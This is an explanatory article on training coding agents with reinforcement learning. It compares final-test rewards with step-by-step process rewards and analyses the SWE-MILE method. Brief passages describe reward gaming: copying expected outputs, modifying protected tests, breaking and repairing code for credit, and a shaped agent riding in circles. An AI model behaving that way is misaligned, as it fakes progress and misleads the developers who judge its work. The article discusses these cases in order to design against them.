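# Step-by-step verification of coding agents as a process reward, and the infrastructure it needs

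## How a coding agent works in a sandbox and how it is trained

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, changing and running the files of a software project. Given a bug report or a feature request, it takes one action at a time and gets a result after each, such as the text of a file, an error message or a list of failing tests. Developers train these agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Usually the model gets one score per attempt, after a final set of tests has run on the finished work. Step-by-step verification adds checks along the way and gives individual actions their own score, called a process reward. Developers hope this lets training distinguish the actions that helped solve the task from those that didn't. The checks require considerable extra computing, and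 a score for a single action can be wrong, or easy to earn without doing the work.

Here, a step is one action by the agent and the result it returns. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the first step to submission, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of its steps. Many papers call a step a "turn" and an episode a "rollout".

### The agent loop

The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, gives it tools and carries out the tool calls it writes. Commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment such as a container or a virtual machine, which holds a copy of the project's files (the repository).

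*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command to list a directory. The harness runs the requested command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a message without a tool call. In training, an episode more often ends with an explicit submit action or at a fixed step limit.

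Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so the prompt keeps growing. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) it can handle in one call. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, which could fill the window, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when the history's length passes a threshold.

*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the path from model to files into four layers. The model writes an action as text. The second layer parses the text into a standard command, the third turns the command into elementary operations such as writing a file, and the fourth, a Linux container, executes them. The output returns to the model through the same layers in reverse.

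The output a coding agent receives depends on the tool it uses. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent five tools. The search tool returns matching file paths or lines of code with some surrounding context. The reading tool returns a range of numbered lines or a list of the changes made so far. The editing tool replaces an exact passage, after checking that the passage occurs as often as the agent expected. Editing doesn't run the code, so a successful edit shows only that the text has changed. To find out whether the program works, the agent needs the fourth tool, a command line, where it can run the project's tests and read which ones failed. The fifth tool submits the work and ends the episode.

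Debugging mostly happens on the command line too. The agent writes a short script that triggers the bug, runs it, and gets an error trace that points to a line in a file. It may then add a print statement or write its own test, and run the code again.

The agent sees only part of its environment. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) defines the true state of the environment as the complete file system, source code and running processes. The agent has only the history of its own actions and their printed results. If an edit breaks a function in a file the agent never opens, and it never runs the test for that function, nothing in its context will show that the function is broken.

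Real episodes are long, and the agent spends most of its steps inspecting the repository rather than changing it. Cui and colleagues report timings for 9,600 training episodes, which contain 455,362 steps, or about 47 each. Only about 38,000 of those steps, or about four per episode, changed the repository. On average, the model took 5.6 seconds to write an action and the sandbox took about one second to execute it.

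### Feedback and reward

Test results can serve as feedback or as the basis for a reward during training. Feedback enters the model's context, so the model can respond to it in its next action. A reward is a number that the training system computes and uses to adjust the model's weights, and the agent does not normally read it. An agent can therefore read test output twenty times in an episode while the training system rewards it only at the end.

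*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) separates the test feedback a model sees while working from the reward it receives at the end. The model wrote programs for competition problems and had up to three attempts at each. After each attempt, the harness ran a set of public tests and, if any failed, added the results to the conversation. Once the public tests passed or the attempts ran out, the harness also ran a set of private tests, whose results the model never saw. The reward was 1 if every public and private test passed and −1 if any failed. The only reward given before the end was a penalty of 0.2 for any response without valid code, which the team added because the model had begun to produce invalid code in its earlier attempts.

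Training raised the share of test problems that Llama 3.1 70B solved within three attempts from 27.5 to 40.1 percent. To test whether the model used the feedback, the team replaced it with the error output of a wrong solution to an unrelated problem. The trained model was then clearly worse at repairing its programs. A reward at the end can therefore teach a model to use feedback it receives along the way, so the case for process rewards cannot rest on the idea that agents have no useful feedback without them.

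Besides grading, the private tests were meant to catch a model that copied expected outputs it had seen into its next answer. Training on real repositories usually works the same way. The agent may run the project's existing tests or write new ones, but it does not see the tests that decide its reward.

### The two kinds of tests

The verifier decides whether the work is correct, and for coding agents it is nearly always a test suite. The standard design comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an accepted change that resolved a reported issue and also touched the project's tests. Jimenez and colleagues added the new tests to the old code and ran them, then applied the human fix and ran them again.

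Fail-to-pass tests check that the reported problem is gone: they fail before the fix and pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, and check that the change has not broken something else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a solution has to pass both sets and that the agent sees neither.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, spell out how the verdict comes about. The harness records the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch to the original repository, and runs every test. With F for the fail-to-pass tests and P for the pass-to-pass tests, the reward is

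R = 1 if every test in F and P passes, and R = 0 otherwise.

An attempt that comes close to solving the task gets no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) uses the same rule for evaluation and notes that it counts a partial fix, a fix that breaks other code, and an attempt that never produced a valid patch as the same failure. The test run behind that verdict produces a separate result for every test, but most training discards these individual results.

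### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. A coding agent's policy is written π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h, which contains the task description and every earlier action and result. Each step can have a reward, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward per episode. Golubev and colleagues give every step but the last a reward of zero, so the total is the result of the final tests.

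A raw reward is hard to learn from, because a success on an easy task means less than a success on a difficult one. Training systems therefore compare. They run a group of episodes on the same task with the same policy (ten, for Golubev and colleagues) and compute for each episode an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group:

advantage = (reward of the episode − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

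Training makes the actions in an episode more probable if the episode's advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. Every token the agent wrote in the episode gets the same advantage. This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). When all ten episodes succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so Golubev and colleagues drop it. Gehring and colleagues used an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which instead trains a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect from a given point.

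The simple recipe works. In 2025, Golubev and colleagues started from an open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved 11 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for fairness. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful episodes raised this to 20 percent, and reinforcement learning with a small penalty for very long episodes raised it to 39 percent. In 2026, the highest score that Cui and colleagues list for the same benchmark is 96.0 percent, for Claude Opus 5.

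### From outcome reward to process reward

An outcome reward is given for the whole episode, based on its final state, while a process reward is given for an individual step. The distinction entered language-model training through mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on school-level problems. They paid people to mark the first major mistake in the model's solutions, and collected 9,856 labels for single steps. Rewarding outcomes and supervising the process produced about the same number of wrong final answers. But among solutions with a correct answer, 12.4 percent of those from the best model trained directly on final answers had a faulty step, against 3.8 percent for a model trained with the step labels.

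Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, extended this to harder problems and 800,000 labels. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores individual steps, and used its scores to pick the best of many finished solutions. The picks were right on 78.2 percent of the test problems, well ahead of those by a model trained on final answers alone. Lightman and colleagues did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test them as a training reward.

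Both teams relied on human readers because they had no dependable way to check a line of reasoning by program. By contrast, a coding agent's edit changes a file on a machine that can run the changed program. After any edit, a training system could copy the repository and run the verifier on the copy without relying on human judgment. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a learned verifier, which predicts whether a step is good, from a programmatic one, which checks it. Repositories allow programmatic verification, at least for steps that change the code.

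The mathematical notion of a correct step is harder to apply to agents. *AgentPRM* (2025), a paper on reward models for agents in general, points out that an agent's decisions are not clearly correct or incorrect, since a web agent that clicks the wrong link can press the back button. Uesato and colleagues count a step as a major mistake if it has to be undone before reaching the solution, but programmers routinely undo changes, and the editing tool of Cui and colleagues has an undo function. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error, but in a repository the steps after a bad edit may repair it. A search or a file read also leaves nothing new to execute. It is therefore more useful to ask how far an agent's step advanced the work, and the methods for rewarding steps differ mainly in how they estimate this.

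### An example episode

We can compare these methods using an invented episode in which a bug involves two files, A and B. The verifier has 4 fail-to-pass tests and 100 pass-to-pass tests, and the agent needs eight steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What it gets back | Fail-to-pass tests passing | Pass-to-pass tests passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for a term from the bug report | A list of matches that includes A and B | 0 of 4 | 100 of 100 |
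| 2 | Reads an irrelevant file | The text of that file | 0 of 4 | 100 of 100 |
| 3 | Reads A | The text of A | 0 of 4 | 100 of 100 |
| 4 | Runs a script that reproduces the bug | The error from the report | 0 of 4 | 100 of 100 |
| 5 | Edits the code | Confirmation of the edit | 2 of 4 | 95 of 100 |
| 6 | Reads B | The text of B | 2 of 4 | 95 of 100 |
| 7 | Edits the code again | Confirmation of the edit | 4 of 4 | 100 of 100 |
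| 8 | Submits | Nothing; the episode ends | 4 of 4 | 100 of 100 |

The two right-hand columns show the results the verifier would produce if it ran after each step. The agent does not see these results, and with an outcome reward the training system runs the verifier only after step 8.

The proportions in this example are realistic, except that an ordinary episode would have several times as many steps, with most of the extra ones spent searching and reading. In SWE-bench, the human fix edits 1.7 files on average, and a task has an average of 120.8 tests, of which 9.1 are fail-to-pass. A few very large tasks raise that last average considerably, since 60 percent of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

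Six of the eight steps don't change the test results, including both the wasted step 2 and the useful step 3. Step 5 fixes half of what the bug report asked for, but the number of passing tests falls from 100 to 97.

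## Rewarding only the end of the episode

Outcome-only training treats an episode as one decision, however many steps it contains. The training system collects a group of episodes on one task, runs the final tests on each finished repository, and converts the results into advantages.

### From test results to advantages

Let K be the number of episodes on one task and R_k the pass-or-fail reward of episode k. GRPO subtracts the average of all K rewards from R_k and divides the result by their standard deviation.

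REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each episode only with the others in its group, and doesn't divide:

RLOO: A_k = R_k − (sum of the other K − 1 rewards) / (K − 1)

Cui and colleagues prefer the leave-one-out version because its value always lies between −1 and 1. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, its advantage would be (K − 1)/K times RLOO's.

Suppose the eight-step episode from the example is one of four on the same task, and one other episode also succeeds. Its leave-one-out advantage is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and each of the two failed episodes gets 0 − 2/3 = −0.67. Other results for the group give other values:

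| Successes out of 4 | RLOO, success | RLOO, failure | GRPO, success | GRPO, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −1.00 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one, and a rare failure likewise.

The advantage then enters the training objective. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) writes out the GRPO objective for a model that produces a single piece of code, and Cui and colleagues apply the same form to each step of an agent. Let ρ be the probability of the step's action under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that ran the episode. Training maximises the average of

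min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. If A is 0.67 and ε is 0.2, the objective rises as the action becomes more probable, but only until it is 20 percent more probable than before. If A is −0.67, it stops rising once the action is 20 percent less probable. The clipping keeps one batch of episodes from changing the model too much.

Every step shares the same A, so in the example, reading an irrelevant file (step 2) and completing the repair (step 7) both get 0.67.

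Teams disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's recipe for training an open model after pretraining, calculates that a lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.75, about 3.9 times what a success gets in an evenly split group. It gets the same 3.75 even if its reward was only 0.1 higher than the others'. That matters when a noisy judge awards partial credit. When Amazon trained a search agent with such a judge, the version without the division scored higher on held-out questions at every matched evaluation. Final tests that give only 0 or 1 don't create such small gaps, but *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5 on coding tasks, also switched the division off. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) describes only subtracting the group's average.

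### Where the credit goes wrong

*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) identifies two errors that follow from spreading the final reward over all steps. Training may reinforce redundant actions because they occurred in a successful episode, and may suppress useful ones because they occurred in a failed episode. Step 2 is an example of the first error. To illustrate the second, suppose that in one of the failed episodes the agent took the same steps as in the successful one up to step 5 and then submitted. It had read the right file, reproduced the bug and made two of the four fail-to-pass tests pass. Each of those steps gets −0.67, including reading A, which gets +0.67 in the successful episode.

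Over many episodes these errors tend to cancel. If all four episodes contain the irrelevant read, it gets 0.67 twice and −0.67 twice, for a total of zero. The edit that completes the repair occurs only in successful episodes, so its total stays positive. The shared advantage is therefore a noisy measure of a step's worth, but not a systematically wrong one. The practical difficulty is that averaging out the noise takes many episodes.

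Averaging doesn't remove harmless waste, however. A step that neither helps nor hurts gets total credit near zero, so training does little to make it rarer. This may partly explain why episodes grew from an average of 79.6 steps to 113.5 when Cui and colleagues trained a model with plain GRPO for comparison. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 53.6 to 58.2 percent. Some teams penalize length. DeepSeek, for example, subtracts an amount from the reward that grows with the number of reasoning tokens, up to a cap.

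On hard tasks, all the episodes in a group often have the same result, which gives the model no training signal. If the model solves a task with probability p and the episodes are independent, the chance that a group of K episodes has uniform results is p^K + (1 − p)^K. For a task that the model solves one time in twenty, this is 81 percent with four episodes and still 19 percent with 32, the number that Ye and colleagues use. Easy tasks have the same problem. Chang and colleagues ran their initial model eight times on each of a set of search questions. It never solved 15.5 percent of them and always solved 31.4 percent, so nearly half would have produced no training signal.

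The usual remedy is to filter. For their coding agent, Chang and colleagues removed tasks that the model solved reliably or never, leaving about 4,000. During training, they also dropped uniform groups and ran extra ones to fill the batch. Ye and colleagues kept only tasks on which a strong model had both succeeded and failed. Filtering saves computing time, but it also removes tasks that are currently too hard, and failed attempts on those tasks often differ widely. One agent may have repaired three of four tests while another never opened the right file, but both get a final reward of 0.

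A broken sandbox can also distort the advantages in a group. If a machine fails to start and the system records a zero, the advantages of the other episodes rise even though their results haven't changed. Chang and colleagues therefore mark such episodes as aborted and remove them from the group before computing advantages. But if the agent itself crashes its environment, DeepSeek counts the episode as a failed attempt.

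### Longer episodes make each result worth less

A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, whether the episode had eight steps or five hundred, which is the step limit Ye and colleagues set. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes outcome-only supervision as growing sparser and noisier per step as episodes lengthen. In a longer episode, more steps other than the one being judged can also affect the final result. If a careless edit at step 90 makes the episode fail, a perfect search at step 3 is penalized too.

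*How Much, Then Where* (2026) measures this effect in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, using a single training seed. It compares a method that gives separate credit to each action with one that spreads credit uniformly over the episode. In episodes of at most five actions, separate credit raised the success rate by 0.4 points, from 94.2 to 94.6 percent. In episodes of 21 or more, it raised the rate by 5.6 points, from 82.6 to 88.2. Longer episodes leave more failures to remove, but the share removed also grew, from about 7 percent in the shortest episodes to 32 percent in the longest. Coding episodes are usually longer than any of these, so the problem could be larger there, but results from the game can't show by how much.

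Each result also takes a long time to produce. In the training run that Cui and colleagues timed, the model spent an average of 327 seconds per episode writing its actions, the tools ran for about 50 seconds, and the final tests took 8.9 seconds. The tests were therefore only about 2 percent of the more than six minutes needed to get one pass or fail. A group of 16 such episodes takes about 1.7 hours of combined running time, and it contributes nothing to the update if all 16 fail. Chang and colleagues say that a training signal for their coding agent took far more resources to obtain than one for mathematics or single-answer programming. They trained for as long as their computing budget allowed rather than until the model stopped improving.

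### Why developers use it anyway

Outcome reward is simple because it requires only a test suite and one run of it per episode, which developers already need for evaluation. They don't have to decide how to weigh a step's progress against final success, or train a model to judge steps.

Rewarding only the end of the episode also leaves the agent free to choose how it works. In the example, step 5 fixes two tests and breaks five others, which step 7 repairs. A reward for the number of passing tests would penalise step 5, although it was a necessary part of the solution. A reward based only on the final tests doesn't penalise such steps, and the agent can't earn anything for steps that merely look productive. If the tests are weak, the agent can still earn the reward with a bad solution, but a step reward based on the same tests would have the same flaw.

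In *Rufus-Air*, Chang and colleagues used this approach to train a coding agent whose only tool was a command line. The only reward was a pass or fail from the final tests, with no step rewards or judge model. The agent's score rose from 65.6 to 67.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 38.8 to 40.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. These are small gains from a short run, and after two further stages of training on other skills, the finished model was back at 65.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The paper is good evidence that the method runs reliably on a large open model, but rather weak evidence of how much the method can improve one.

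*CodeMidas* makes a stronger case. Ye and colleagues trained MiMo-V2.5 with GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward on 5,545 tasks, in which the agent had to rebuild functions removed from open-source projects. The scores rose on all five outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Repairing reported issues | 10.0 | 21.7 |
| ProgramBench | Building whole programs (share with at least 95 percent of tests passing) | 4.5 | 21.5 |
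| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 63.7 | 72.2 |

The other two benchmarks were SWE-bench Pro and one for translating code from C to Rust. The choice of tasks mattered a great deal. With the same algorithm and settings, DeepSWE reached 17.6 percent when trained on 1,000 filtered tasks and 19.1 percent on 3,000, but only 17.1 percent on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks. If a team sees little improvement from outcome reward, the problem may be its tasks rather than how it assigns credit.

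Training also changed how the agent worked, although no step had a reward of its own. Between early and late training, the agent went from an average of 27.2 searches and file reads before its first edit to 40.1, and from 2.0 different checks after its last edit to 2.5. Episodes in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than other episodes on the same task at the same point in training. Habits that raise the success rate are more common in successful episodes, so the shared advantage can strengthen them without anyone having to identify them.

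The increase in exploration is harder to interpret. Exploration grew by almost half, but episodes with more of it passed only 0.7 points more often, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of it may be harmless waste, which outcome reward doesn't discourage. But training didn't lengthen episodes on every benchmark. The average rose from 37 to 50 steps on SWE-bench Pro, where the agent repairs issues, and fell from 155 to 123 on ProgramBench.

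*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why such habits can appear. It considers models that read a chain of reasoning and give a verdict on it, and are rewarded only for the verdict. If the verdicts become accurate, and the right verdict depends largely on whether the individual steps are correct, then what the model writes before its verdict must contain information about those steps. The argument is weaker when steps determine success only indirectly, as is usual in a repository, where the agent can undo a bad edit.

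Cui and colleagues say that final outcomes are still the predominant source of reward for coding agents. It is less clear how the developers of the strongest models reward coding, because even a detailed report can leave this out. DeepSeek reports that its coding tasks have both fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass checks, and that its post-training used no new algorithms. It attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to better and more plentiful tasks and environments. It doesn't specify whether a coding episode must pass every check to receive any reward, or whether intermediate steps are rewarded. For a mode in which several agents work together, it adds a bonus for delegation and communication and a penalty for delay, so the reward includes more than the final result in at least that mode.

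### Does learning from outcomes need more data?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares process and outcome supervision mathematically. It considers a fixed set of n recorded episodes, each with H steps, where every step has a true reward that depends on the current state and action. The learner receives each of these rewards under process supervision, but only their sum under outcome supervision.

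Their method recovers the missing rewards from the sums. From a set of N candidate reward functions, the learner picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals, by least squares. It then uses this function, r̂, to fill in a reward for every step, and passes the completed data to any algorithm that needs step rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that, for any policy π, with probability at least 1 − δ,

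| value of π according to r̂ − true value of π | ≤ c · H^(3/2) · √( C · log(N/δ) / n )

where c is a constant. C measures how well the recorded data cover what π does: it is the largest ratio, over all pairs of a state and an action, between how often π reaches the pair and how often the policy that collected the data did.

C compares single decisions rather than whole episodes. Suppose a recorded agent made 20 successive choices between two options at random, and the state is just the number of the current choice. A policy that always takes the first option makes each choice twice as often as the recorded agent did, so C is 2, but it produces its full sequence of choices about a million times as often. Before this result, the standard worry was that outcome supervision would need data in proportion to the larger ratio, which grows exponentially with episode length.

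The proof has to account for errors that cancel within an episode, as when r̂ overrates the first half and underrates the second by the same amount, leaving the total correct. Jia and colleagues assume that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Episodes that reach the same state by different routes can therefore continue in the same ways. If r̂'s accumulated error up to that state differed between routes, the error on a given continuation couldn't cancel it for every route, and r̂ would get some recorded totals wrong. So if r̂ matches the recorded totals, its accumulated error up to any frequently visited state must be nearly the same for every route, and r̂ will also give accurate totals for a new policy that mostly visits such states.

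Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in H, and that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. GRPO, for example, does not estimate how much each step contributed to the total reward. The polynomial factors could still be large, since the number of episodes the bound requires grows with H³, which is over 100,000 for a 47-step episode.

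The assumptions fit coding agents poorly. They require the true reward function to be among the candidates and the data to cover the decisions of the policy under study. A coding agent acts on its whole history, and if the state is that history, two episodes share a state only if they have been identical so far. C then becomes as large as the ratio for whole episodes, as Jia and colleagues point out for language models whose state is all the text so far.

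The theorem also covers only data collected in advance, whereas a coding agent in training generates new episodes as it learns. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when a suitable measure of coverage is small. But they also construct a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on d features, where learning from outcomes takes a number of episodes exponential in d. With step rewards, a number that grows roughly as d² is enough.

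A more basic mismatch is that both papers use "process supervision" to mean revealing the true reward of each step, and these rewards add up to the total. If the true reward of a coding task is the result of the final tests, every earlier step has a true reward of zero, so process and outcome supervision give identical data. Test results from the middle of an episode are extra observations about the repository, and the theorem doesn't address how much an agent could learn from them.

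## Running the tests after each edit

The most direct way to reward a step is to run the verifier before and after an edit and score the difference. In September 2026, Cui and colleagues built a training method, SWE-MILE, around this idea. It keeps the pass-or-fail reward for the finished work and adds a small positive or negative reward to each step.

The credit for each step is the change in a potential, a number that measures progress on the task. A step that lowers the potential gets negative credit. SWE-MILE combines one potential based on test results with another based on finding the right files.

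### What the potentials measure

Whenever a step changes the repository, the training system runs the hidden tests on the new state. Such a run is a probe. It takes place in a second sandbox while the agent carries on, so it adds only about two seconds to an episode. Let p be the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and b the share of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. Then

verification potential = p − 0.1 · d − 0.5 · b

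where d is 1 if at least one pass-to-pass test fails, and 0 otherwise. The potential starts at 0 and reaches 1 when every test passes. If an edit breaks everything and fixes nothing, it falls to −0.6.

There are two penalties because pass-to-pass tests often outnumber fail-to-pass tests by a factor of ten or a hundred. In a suite with 1,000 pass-to-pass tests, the proportional penalty for breaking one is only 0.0005, so the flat penalty of 0.1 is there to make any regression noticeable.

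Most steps don't change the repository, so they leave the verification potential unchanged. The navigation potential rewards some of these steps. It is the average score of the files that the reference patch (the human fix) changed, or of a list of relevant files if the dataset has one. Each file scores 0 at first, 0.2 once its path has appeared in search results, and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. A file's score never falls, so reading it twice earns nothing extra. The harness scores what the agent received, so a read that fails with "file not found" doesn't count.

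The overall potential Φ is a weighted sum, and the reward for step t is the change in it:

Φ = 0.05 · navigation potential + 0.2 · verification potential

r_t = Φ_t − Φ_(t−1)

A good edit usually depends on earlier searches and reads. SWE-MILE therefore gives each step a fraction of the rewards that come after it, which Cui and colleagues call backward credit:

credit_t = r_t + 0.2 · (0.9 · r_(t+1) + 0.9² · r_(t+2) + …)

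A malformed tool call or an attempt to modify protected tests also carries a penalty of 0.25. The training system adds the credit to the episode's leave-one-out advantage, and the sum determines how strongly training reinforces the step.

### Scoring the example episode

In the eight-step example, suppose A and B are the two files in the reference patch. After step 5, two of the four fail-to-pass tests pass and five of the 100 pass-to-pass tests fail. The verification potential is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.375, and with the weight of 0.2, the reward for the step is 0.075. Step 7 raises the potential from 0.375 to 1, so its reward is 0.125.

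| Step | Φ after the step | Change in Φ | Backward credit | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search that lists A and B | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.039 |
| 2. Read an irrelevant file | 0.010 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 3. Read A | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.051 |
| 4. Reproduce the bug | 0.030 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 5. First edit | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.099 |
| 6. Read B | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.043 |
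| 7. Second edit | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 8. Submit | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two edits get the most credit, as they should. Step 5 earns a reward even though fewer tests pass in total, because the potential measures the two kinds of tests separately. But the useless step 2 gets 0.032, almost as much as step 4, which reproduced the bug. Backward credit depends only on the size and timing of later gains, so a useless step earns as much as a useful one would at the same point in the run.

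The credits are also small compared with the outcome advantage. If two of four episodes succeed, every step in this successful episode starts with an advantage of 0.67, and the credits raise step 2 to 0.70 and step 7 to 0.79. In a failed episode that follows the same path but submits after step 5, the half-finished repair gets −0.67 + 0.075 = −0.59, so training still discourages it.

The credit matters more when nearly all episodes in a group have the same result. Cui and colleagues run 16 episodes per task. If only one succeeds, each failure has an outcome advantage of −1/15, or −0.067, so a credit of 0.075 makes the half-finished repair's advantage slightly positive. If all 16 fail, the credits have no effect, because for bug repair Cui and colleagues discard such groups before computing advantages and try the task again later. Their method therefore doesn't solve the problem of tasks too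 hard to produce a single success.

### The shaping theorem

Rewards for intermediate progress can change what an agent learns to do. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts a well-known 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because part of every lap led towards the goal.

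Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this. Give every state s a potential Φ(s), and let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a move from state s to state s′, add

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. This holds however badly the potential has been chosen. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any other form of added reward may change which policy is best.

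The reason is easiest to see without discounting (γ = 1). Over an episode of N steps, the added rewards sum to

(Φ_1 − Φ_0) + (Φ_2 − Φ_1) + … + (Φ_N − Φ_(N−1)) = Φ_N − Φ_0

The intermediate potentials cancel, so a cyclist who completes a circle gains nothing. The starting potential Φ_0 is the same for every attempt at a task, so it can't favour one policy over another.

The final potential Φ_N can change which outcome the agent prefers. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. With the added reward, the agent prefers the one with no reward for any γ above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including at a step limit, prevents this. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which applies the theorem to the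 programs that control language-model agents, includes this condition in its definition.

SWE-MILE doesn't meet the condition. The example episode ends with a potential of 0.25, and failed episodes keep whatever potential they have reached. If we treat the changes in potential as ordinary rewards, any success still earns more than any failure, since a success totals at least 1.2 and a failure less than 0.25. But training optimizes the average reward, which can be higher for a policy that solves fewer tasks. If we leave navigation aside, a policy that solves half its tasks and makes no progress on the rest averages 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60. A policy that solves only 45 percent but always fixes three of four tests in the rest averages 0.45 × 1.2 + 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.62.

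Backward credit also breaks the cancellation because it counts each change in potential several times. In the example, the changes add up to 0.25, but the credits add up to 0.42. If many steps precede a gain, their combined backward credit can approach 1.8 times the gain, so taking more steps to reach the same repair increases the total credit.

The theorem is also about rewards, whereas SWE-MILE adds its credit directly to the advantage. Klassen notes that, for any policy, potential-based shaping lowers the expected future reward of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The actions' true advantages therefore stay the same, though shaping can make them easier to estimate. SWE-MILE, however, is designed to raise the advantage of actions that increase the potential. It also doesn't subtract a group average from the credit, so an action that every episode contains, such as opening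 the file named in the bug report, gets a positive credit every time.

Cui and colleagues say that the theorem inspired their method, but they don't claim that its guarantee applies to it. They argue that using differences discourages an agent from deliberately breaking and repairing code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a bonus an agent can collect only once may change which episodes training prefers. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether SWE-MILE's credits lead to better agents.

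### Results

For bug repair, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, on 1,952 Python tasks. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified and on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, with four attempts per task. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the average number of steps per episode. The last four rows show results with parts of SWE-MILE removed.

| Training | Verified | Steps | Pro | Steps |
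|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 58.2 | 113.5 | 33.9 | 111.6 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8 | 81.8 | 39.3 | 78.4 |
| Without either potential | 59.4 | 115.5 | 34.7 | 115.6 |
| Without the navigation potential | 62.0 | 87.3 | 38.0 | 87.8 |
| Without the verification potential | 60.7 | 96.4 | 35.8 | 95.7 |
| Without backward credit | 61.4 | 94.4 | 38.3 | 89.2 |

SWE-MILE beat GRPO by 5.6 points on Verified and 5.4 on Pro. The version without either potential keeps the method's other features, so it is a better baseline for measuring the effect of the step credit itself. Against that baseline, the credit added 4.4 points on Verified and 4.6 on Pro. Credit for test results contributed more than credit for file navigation, but an agent with only the navigation credit still did better than one with neither. Backward credit also helped, even though it treats steps 2 and 4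 in the example alike.

Outcome reward alone made episodes much longer, while SWE-MILE kept them about the same length. Cui and colleagues think that intermediate test results help the model concentrate on effective changes earlier. A smaller difference between the runs, in how they reward agents that pass the tests but hit the step or context limit, may also have contributed. SWE-MILE reduces the outcome reward more the earlier the repair was complete, so an agent that finished the repair at step 150 and kept going to step 200 gets 0.75. The run without potentials can't use the probes for this, so it gives all such agents 0.6.

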